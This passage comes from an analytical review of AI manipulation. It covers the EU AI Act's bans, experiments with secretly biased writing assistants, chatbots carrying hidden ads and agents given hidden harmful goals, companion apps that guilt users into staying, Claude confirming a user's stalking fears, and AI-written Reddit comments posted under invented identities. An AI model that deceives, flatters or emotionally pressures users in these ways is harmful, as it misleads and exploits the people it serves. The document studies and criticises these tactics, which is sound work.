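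The lonely man with the companion chatbot may not be covered by either ban. The chatbot's emotional appeals could well count as a manipulative technique. But under the first ban, an authority also has to show that the messages appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and he may fully understand that he is staying up another hour to talk to software. If he had also recently lost his job, he might belong to a group protected by the second ban, but that ban would apply only if the chatbot exploited his unemployment rather than his loneliness.

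The exclusion has some logic, since everyone is sad or lonely at times and a ban that covered those states would protect everyone. But it fits badly with people's worry that conversational AI can find out when a particular person is weak. Among Susser and colleagues' examples, a debt coming due might qualify under the second ban, but a specific fear would not unless it was due to age, disability or social position.

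### Why the shopping assistant is probably legal under the AI Act

The European Commission recognises physical, psychological and financial harm. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, whether it adds to other harms, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort do not normally count as significant, although an authority may judge the same harm more strictly when it happens to a child.

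This condition separates the recurring cases better than any of the others:

| Condition | Secretly sponsored headphones | Free bets for gambling addicts | Companion that keeps a lonely man talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably: hidden payment, slanted advice | Probably: an offer timed to exploit addiction | Probably: emotional appeals when he tries to leave |
| Material distortion | Probably, if it works as well as in Salvi's experiment | Probably, if the offers bring back people who were leaving | Uncertain, since he may understand his choice |
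| Significant harm | Very unlikely | Likely, if he loses a lot of money | Only if he becomes dependent or his health suffers |
| Causal link | Little harm to trace | Betting records could show it | Hard to separate from the effects of his divorce |

The headphone buyer may have paid €40 too much or ended up with a less comfortable pair. The Commission's example of financial harm is a chatbot that sells fraudulent products and causes people significant losses. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, though other EU laws still apply to them. Failing to disclose the assistant's payment may well be a misleading omission under consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm.

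The number of people affected is on the Commission's list, but the guidelines also say that the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case". An overcharge of a few euros would therefore fail the test even if a million shoppers paid it. The American rule on unfair practices would allow the FTC to count the total loss. The AI Act has more room for harm that builds up in one person, which *Recital 29* explicitly includes, so the ban would be more likely to cover an assistant that overcharged the same customer on every purchase for ten years.

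If the assistant used the same tactics to sell high-risk investments instead of headphones, it might break the law because the customer could lose her savings, even though the conversation would be no more manipulative. To apply the ban, an authority therefore needs to know what the user stood to lose as well as whether the transcript contains manipulative wording.

In the gambler's case, an authority would probably start with the first ban, because it is unclear whether his addiction counts as a disability or his losses count as a social or economic situation.

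### Whether the ban is too narrow

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban's conditions set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements. A high threshold leaves some harmful manipulation outside the ban, and subjective conditions make it hard for a company to know whether its product is legal.

There is a good case for keeping the threshold for harm high, because the AI Act bans a system from the market entirely and violations carry large fines. The Act defines the techniques so broadly that, without the requirement of significant harm, the ban might cover ordinary advice and products that may be useful. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which is legal because the temporary discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. Consumer law is a better tool for a misleading recommendation of headphones.

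This defence works less well where no one is selling anything. A chatbot might, for example, gradually shift a user's political opinions without her noticing. The guidelines mention the formation of opinions and values several times, but it is hard to say when a changed opinion amounts to significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this criterion to be difficult to apply, and notes that profiling voters could significantly affect them without significantly harming them. The EU has separate rules on political advertising, but a chatbot can be politically biased without anyone having paid for it.

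The ban is also weak on emotional dependence. The European Commission acknowledges that psychological harm may build up slowly and is harder to measure. In its examples, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, may be illegal, but a human-like companion app that keeps users engaged is legal if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The two apps could use similar messages, and a provider might have to watch its users for months to learn which kind it had built. The ban covers likely harm as well as actual harm, but showing that harm is likely requires prior study.

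A provider can also point to other causes. If a user becomes depressed because of life events the provider could not have foreseen, the Commission does not hold the provider responsible. This is reasonable, but lonely and unhappy people are the most likely both to become dependent on a companion chatbot and to have other explanations for their distress. Separating the chatbot's effect from those other causes would require comparing these users with similar people who used a version that did less to encourage dependence. The provider could arrange that comparison far more easily than an authority could.

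### Enforcement and amendments

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the Commission announced that enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026. Xinhua reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. People must suspect hidden influence before they can complain about it, so the better a company hides it, the less likely its victims are to complain.

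In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act, described in the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Most were meant to simplify compliance, but they also added a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for this ban, which complement the existing guidelines. For the bans on manipulation and exploitation, the Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, still refers companies to the 2025 guidelines.

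Authorities should find the new ban easier to apply because it concerns what a system generates, which they can check by testing an app and looking at the pictures. To enforce the bans on manipulation and exploitation, they must also find out how the system's words affected people and how much harm this caused.

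## Experiments on whether people notice being steered by AI

Since 2023, several research teams have run experiments in which people use an AI system with a secret bias. The researchers measure how far the system shifts participants' choices or opinions, and try to find out whether participants noticed the bias. Most don't notice it, and a fair number shift towards it, though it is less clear that they shift because they didn't notice.

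### Writing assistants with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can also introduce opinions into their writing. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest used an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested more text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to defend social media for about half of these users and to criticise it for the others.

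People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of this was probably laziness, since people could accept a suggestion by pressing a key. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), another study of writing suggestions, warns that paid participants may care less than ordinary users whether the text reflects what they mean. In a more informative survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one).

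To measure awareness, the researchers asked people whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Only 10% of the people who agreed with the assistant noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About 34% of the people who agreed thought it had affected their argument, as did about 20% of the others.

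These answers are decent evidence that people missed the assistant's slant, although the wording mixes up whether its suggestions were balanced with whether they were reasonable, and a one-sided suggestion can still be reasonable. The answers are weaker evidence that people missed the assistant's effect on their own views. The favourable assistant raised the share of favourable answers by only 10 percentage points, so most people who denied that it had changed their minds may have been right.

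A better clue comes from the end of the study, when the researchers asked people what they had thought about social media *before* the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but people remembered theirs as slightly closer to what the assistant had argued, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some of them had apparently changed their minds without realising it.

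*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in Science Advances in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone, while reading the list had a weaker effect.

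About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. These people selected themselves, which is a reason for caution. But selection probably made their shift look smaller than it was, because in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Warning some participants about the bias before the task didn't reduce the shift in opinion, and neither did telling others about it afterwards. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable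 and balanced.

The failed warnings pose a problem for the hidden-influence account. If people shift just as far when they know about the bias, then on Strudler's definition their ignorance of it doesn't cause the shift. But people can't learn from such a warning what fair suggestions would have looked like, or how much to correct for the difference. They may know about the bias and still be unaware of its effect on them. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better next to the suggestions.

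*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion. The researchers had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss politics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the results on warnings, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to recognise the bias.

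### Advertisements inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its replies. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, and had them use it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some participants got no advertisements, some got unlabelled ones, and some got replies with advertisements and a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. The chatbot advertised products about eight times per conversation. In one cover letter, it had the applicant, a teacher, praise the design software Canva.

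In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the 58 people who had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only a few clicked it. Some people asked the chatbot directly, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

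The survey asked about advertising only after people had rated the chatbot, much like a funnelled debriefing, so those questions can't have influenced the ratings. With the more capable of two language models, people rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when it included unlabelled advertisements than when it had none. Some apparently mistook the advertising links for references. But each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, so small differences in ratings may be due to chance.

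The experiment shows that people can be unaware of an advertisement's aim, but it doesn't show how many products such advertisements would sell. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report that many participants said the AI had influenced them and affected their decisions, but the original study's counts of these participants include people who used the chatbot without advertisements. A person can also take the chatbot's advice, for example by planning to follow its baking tips, without buying anything from a sponsor.

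Other researchers have tested choices directly. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) describes an early proof of concept in which a GPT-4 shopping assistant asked people about their preferences and then steered them towards one product. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is larger and more realistic. Besides the chatbot that openly praised sponsored books, it included one that was told to hide its intent. In a third version, users were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books were labelled "Sponsored".

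After people chose a book, the researchers asked whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

| Version of the chatbot | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
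|---|---|---|
| Neutral descriptions, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Persuasion, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Only 22% of people with the undisclosed persuading chatbot reported any bias, although those who did usually named the right books. The published figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally, so some of the 22% were probably guessing. Treating 22% as the hit rate and 10% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.5. That is poor detection, but it is above zero, so these shoppers as a group were not strictly unaware.

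Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Compared with neutral descriptions, the persuading chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, while the one that hid its intent raised it by only 14. The second chatbot wrote less about the sponsored books and was less dismissive of the others. A company that wants to maximize sales would therefore choose the version that people notice more often, as with the aggressive dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. A company that worries about its reputation might prefer the version that hides its intent.

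The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. By the formula for disclosure comparisons, about a sixth of the effect depended on people not being told:

(61.2 − 55.5) / (61.2 − 26.8) ≈ 0.17

The margin of error allows anything from none of the effect to a little over a third. The researchers also tested the warning a few weeks after the versions with neutral descriptions and undisguised persuasion, and no group got the warning with neutral descriptions, so they couldn't separate the effect of distrust from that of secrecy. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that secrecy caused most of the effect. Someone who learns that a company is paying for the praise has still read it, and has read nothing equally good about the other books.

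The low detection score after a warning seems surprising, since on-screen labels identified the sponsored books. People may have ignored the labels, or they may not have considered openly labelled promotion to be "bias". The question doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is a poor measure of awareness for this group.

The researchers also let people swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between versions, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. A more mundane explanation is that the sponsored books were a random selection of titles that matched people's requests, so people lost little by choosing one. When the researchers explained the experiment and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly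 one in seven of those who had kept it. The decline was the same among people the researchers had warned in advance, which suggests that they hadn't fully absorbed the warning or that the word "manipulation" put people off.

A notice about the payment might therefore not protect the headphone buyer much. But participants were choosing a free book, and someone spending €200 of her own money has more reason to think about what "sponsored" means. Nobody has shown that the labels would be equally weak for a purchase like hers.

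### Agents with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested harmful advice on 233 participants. They gave participants imaginary problems that were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might have a low price but require an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

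The neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had a hidden goal of steering people towards one of the harmful options, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful option (financial) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (financial) | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional) |
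|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The article's abstract gives a higher figure of 35.8% for the neutral agent on financial problems, but the gap is large either way.

The list of tactics didn't help the language model steer people, so a model given only a goal can evidently come up with its own tactics. The list may have made people more suspicious about financial advice, but the percentages correspond to 11 of 38 people compared with 5 of 38, a difference that could be chance.

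The last two columns probably understate how many people were suspicious, because they count only participants who raised the subject in their comments without being asked. The researchers also cite the share of people who found the manipulative agents helpful, between 76% and 87%, as evidence that people were unaware of the hidden goal, but someone can find an adviser helpful and still suspect that he is selling something. The experiment had no group that knew about the goal, so it can't show whether the agents needed to hide it.

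The sample was also small compared with the 10,101 people in a Google DeepMind study of AI manipulation. Participants made decisions for an imaginary person about products with no brand names, so they had little information except what the agent told them, which may have made them easier to sway. The agent with tactics sometimes invented information, so part of its influence came from ordinary deception.

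### Facts, personality and individual weaknesses

The largest experiments on AI persuasion give little support to the common fear that AI will find and exploit each person's weaknesses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

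Giving the model personal information about the participant, such as age, party, initial opinion and the reasons for it, added 0.43 points to the average shift in opinion, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was much more effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, was less effective than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

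When one version of GPT-4o was told to use lots of information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a different model to make things up led to more false claims without making it more persuasive.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, came to the opposite conclusion about tailoring. Across seven studies with 1,788 people, they found that messages written by AI were more influential when they matched the reader's psychology. In one study, 471 people compared iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for different personalities. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the advertisement for extraverts by 0.29 standard deviations. Matching also worked for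 openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the iPhone study, people compared an advertisement for extraverts with one for introverts, so the tailored message only had to beat one written for the opposite personality. Hackenburg's personalised arguments had to beat strong general ones. Matz and colleagues also asked which advertisement seemed more effective, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports a matching effect for real political advertisements, likewise measured how persuasive people thought the advertisements were. But Hackenburg's models had information about people's politics and background, not their personality, so the experiment can't rule out an advantage from personality matching.

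In the iPhone study, the researchers told one group that an AI had written the advertisements, and another that it had also tailored them to different personalities. They found that these disclosures made no significant difference to the matching effects, though with about 157 people in each group they could have missed a moderate one. An extravert may simply like a lively advertisement, even after learning that it was tailored to extraverts.

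These experiments tested whether AI can tailor a message to traits such as extraversion or party membership, which aren't weaknesses. Good teachers also tailor what they say to each person. The experiments didn't test whether AI can exploit someone's debts, grief or addiction. Sabour's experiment came closer to testing this, since the manipulative agents had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with each person's personality scores. But every agent had those scores, including the neutral one, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed. People with low self-esteem were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful financial option, but the researchers checked many traits and found weaker evidence for most of the others.

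For good ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who may include those most at risk from exploitation. The evidence therefore suggests that AI can steer ordinary people without finding a personal weakness, by using one-sided facts and the trust they place in a knowledgeable adviser. We can infer very little from it about how far AI could push someone who is already in trouble. Personalisation could add little to AI's influence on average and still have a large effect on a few people.

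### How well the experiments measured awareness

Most of these experiments concern unawareness of the aim, and they differ in how they tested for it.

| Experiment | What people could miss | How researchers checked | Did they tell some people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | The assistant's slant and its effect | Questions about balance and influence | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant's slant and its effect | Similar questions | Yes, before or after writing |
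| Tang and colleagues | That a product mention was an advertisement | General questions, then specific ones | Yes, with a small label |
| Salvi and colleagues | That the chatbot favoured some books | A direct question after the choice | Yes, with a warning and labels |
| Sabour and colleagues | The agent's hidden goal | Spontaneous comments | No |

Participants answered all of the questions after the conversation, but they were unlikely to forget their suspicions so soon. Asking about bias during the conversation would have been worse, because it would have alerted them to the possibility.

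Direct questions may prompt people to say yes, which makes the low figures more convincing. Salvi and colleagues practically invited people to say that the chatbot was biased, but more than three-quarters of those who had just used the undisclosed persuading chatbot did not do so.

Whether people notice the effect is much less well tested. Asking "did this change your mind?" can't show this, because many people's minds didn't change. None of these teams reports comparing people's guesses about what they would have chosen without the AI to a control group's actual choices. Williams-Ceci's team could have made a similar check by asking people to recall the opinions they had given weeks earlier.

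There is also little evidence on how long the effects last. The experiments with hidden bias measured people's choices or opinions in the same session. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after their conversation with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion remained. That is a lot for a conversation of about nine minutes, but GPT-4o was arguing openly about politics, so the result may not apply to autocompleted sentences. Duration matters less for a shopping assistant, because the effect only has to last until the user makes a purchase.

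### Why these effects are more believable than priming

The effects in these experiments are more plausible than those in behavioural priming research, whose collapse may make readers suspicious of other studies in which people change without knowing it. A chatbot that calls one book unforgettable and another slow to get going gives the user reasons to choose the first, whereas the words about old age in Bargh's priming experiment gave participants no reason to walk more slowly. The user also reads the chatbot's descriptions consciously while trying to decide, and if she believes them, it would be strange if they had no effect.

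She doesn't notice the steering because she sees only one conversation. To recognise that the advice was slanted, she would have to know what an unbiased chatbot would have told her about the same books, which nothing on the screen shows her. She can therefore miss the slant even when her perception and reasoning are working well.

A person can consciously consider and accept an argument without realising that the assistant offered arguments for only one side. So people's unawareness of the assistant's slant isn't enough to support Jakesch and colleagues' further suggestion that its influence was at least partly subconscious.

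In Williams-Ceci's experiment, reading the ideas in a list had less effect than getting them as suggestions from the assistant. If the assistant worked like priming, which supposedly makes certain ideas easier to bring to mind, the list should have worked about as well. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* concludes that how easily the ideas come to mind can't fully explain the effect. People may have come to believe what they found themselves writing, or they may have paid more attention to suggestions that interrupted them than to a list they could skim.

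The AI studies also used much larger samples than the priming experiments. With about 500 people in each group, Jakesch and colleagues had nearly a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. Bargh's team, with 30 students in each experiment, would have had less than a 10% chance. Salvi's and Williams-Ceci's experiments were also preregistered, whereas preregistered studies of priming failed to support it.

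Close replications of priming succeeded only when an original author took part. The AI writing experiments may have a similar problem, because four of the five researchers behind the 2023 experiment also worked on the 2026 ones. This is not a great worry for the general claim that biased AI text can shift opinions, since Fisher's team and Hackenburg's found much the same with chatbots. But an independent team still needs to test the more surprising claim that suggestions shift the opinions of people who accept none of them.

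## Manipulation observed in AI products in use

In an experiment, researchers know what the chatbot is meant to do because they wrote its instructions. Outsiders who study a product on the market usually see only its replies and have to infer whether anyone designed those replies to influence people. But these outsiders can learn about people with real worries and habits, including some whom ethics rules exclude from experiments.

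### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some real companion apps behave like the lonely man's chatbot, which tells him how much it will miss him. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied six popular apps that offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In logs from an older chatbot, 23% of conversations contained a farewell, compared with about 12% for two newer ones. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app can often detect when an engaged user is about to leave.

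To collect replies, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot. They then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app. The article's abstract calls these "real farewells", although they were scripted and only the apps' replies were real.

Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz and averaged 37.4% across five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something worth staying for.

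The two coders almost always agreed, which shows that they applied their categories consistently, but not that the categories identify manipulation. For example, an affectionate relative might also say "You're leaving already?" On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some of the clinginess may have been part of a role written for fun. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know whether the companies wanted these replies or the models learned them in training.

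In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion the researchers built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies. In a separate study, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
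|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. The participants had said goodbye because the software prompted them to, during time they had set aside for a paid study, so the tactics might work less well on people who need to be somewhere else.

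De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the hint about one more thing may escape detection, because it kept people chatting longest without making readers want to quit the app. Yet readers rated it, like the other four tactics, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They seem to have noticed the manipulation but not minded it much. Their ratings are weak evidence about what users notice mid-conversation, when nobody is asking them about manipulation. Some participants in the chat experiment did recognise the tactic, and complained on Reddit that the chatbot was "clingy" or "possessive".

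A chatbot that begs someone not to leave isn't hiding much, so a test based on exploited weakness fits this case better than one based on hidden influence. The weaknesses here, though, are curiosity and good manners, which most people share. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a strong bond with the chatbot. These experiments don't show whether the pleading works better on someone who is lonely and has used the app for months, which is a more important question.

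### What people told Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had access to what real users wrote. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They used software to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for conversations that might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks:

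- that the user would come to believe something false
- that she would let Claude make moral judgements for her
- that she would hand over decisions that depend on her own values

The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

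These rates are rough. When the researchers checked the grading model against human graders, over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter because the problem is rare. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Other errors lower the rates. The screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, and people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

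Claude more often agreed enthusiastically with what the user already suspected than invented falsehoods itself, which it seldom did. For instance, it replied "CONFIRMED" to someone who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking her. Users usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention, so it wouldn't cover these conversations, because nobody planned to give users these beliefs. Klenk's account might cover them if training had taught the model to say whatever pleased people, whether or not it gave them good reasons.

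Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe risks had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower where users had acted against their values, which is to be expected because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret.

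This pattern is consistent with users being unaware of the effect. A woman who has just become convinced of a conspiracy will probably think that Claude helped her discover the truth, and thank it. Her satisfaction therefore doesn't show that the conversation was good for her, and a company that trains its models on users' ratings may reward the behaviour that misled her. However, people choose which conversations to rate, and she may have liked something else about this one.

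The logs, like any transcript, can't show what she would have believed otherwise, and she may have arrived already convinced. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether she had changed her mind by the next day. Anthropic could run a randomised comparison with a version of Claude that challenges such beliefs, but it would need to ask users' permission first, and the most suspicious might refuse.

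### Secret AI comments on Reddit

For four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post comments without permission on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments. The bots took on invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

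The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that critics objected mainly because nobody had consented. The researchers replied that their findings would help people understand AI manipulation and defend against it. The moderators feared that publishing the results would encourage more such experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

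The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the committee's decisions were not legally binding. According to Retraction Watch, the lead researcher received a formal warning and the university promised stricter reviews. The team then decided not to publish, so there is no reliable figure for how many people changed their minds because of the comments.

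The forum's members knew that the comments were meant to change their minds, because that is what the forum is for. They didn't know that software had written the comments or that they were part of an experiment. The invented identities probably matter more than either of these facts, because a reader has some reason to believe a trauma counsellor about trauma, and the counsellor didn't exist. This is ordinary deception, and it would have been just as deceptive if a student had written the comments.

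### How chatbots label advertisements

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). According to Qiu and Mei, Microsoft says its Copilot puts advertisements below the answer and explains how they relate to the conversation. Google says advertisements can appear inside its AI-written search summaries in some countries, and Anthropic says Claude will have none.

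By August, advertisements were common in ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that the marketing firm SE Ranking tried more than 50,000 commercial prompts and saw advertisements on about 26% of them, sometimes for unrelated products. OpenAI was also changing its advertising rules quickly. In June it replaced the label "Sponsored" with "Ad", according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). In August it allowed some advertisements for health and financial products, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), which counts four rule changes since March.

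OpenAI tells advertisers in *Ads in ChatGPT* that it selects advertisements using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, other information from the person's use of ChatGPT. It says it doesn't show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to test who sees the advertisements, and found that those representing lower-income users were more likely to see them (Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*). Any exploitation through these advertisements would therefore fall more heavily on poorer people, though greater exposure isn't itself exploitation.

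In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one audit of advertisements in deployed chatbots, presumably this one. They report that it found ChatGPT's advertisements below the answer and separate from it. This supports OpenAI's description of where the advertisements appear, but it doesn't test the company's claim that they don't influence the answers. Testing that would require comparing answers with and without the advertising.

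Pouryousef and colleagues' own study found advertising that was closer to the secretly sponsored shopping assistant. AI agents often get information from outside services, such as a shop's product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, the researchers examined 101,363 of these services and found evidence of advertising in 579 (0.57%). They collected 6,499 advertisements from 226 services. Only 9.3% had an explicit label such as "sponsored", and about two-thirds of the links concealed their destination. Asking to buy something instead of just asking about it often changed the advertisements, but not how a service labelled them.

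Even when a service labels an advertisement, the label goes to the AI model, which may leave it out of its answer. The headphone buyer and the company running her assistant could then both be unaware of the payment. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag for paid items, which the app would show to the user whatever the model wrote.

Most of the identifiable advertisements, however, were affiliate links, which earn the service a commission if someone buys. A service may earn commission on many competing products, so it has a reason to encourage a purchase but not necessarily to favour one brand. Sponsored items, which are more like the headphone case, came from only nine services. The researchers didn't measure how many people saw the advertisements or bought something because of them. They also couldn't test services that require a login, which may carry more advertising.

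### What courts have decided about vulnerable users

The most serious claims about chatbots and vulnerable people are in lawsuits, and nearly all remain unproven. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records on an app maker's website, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026.

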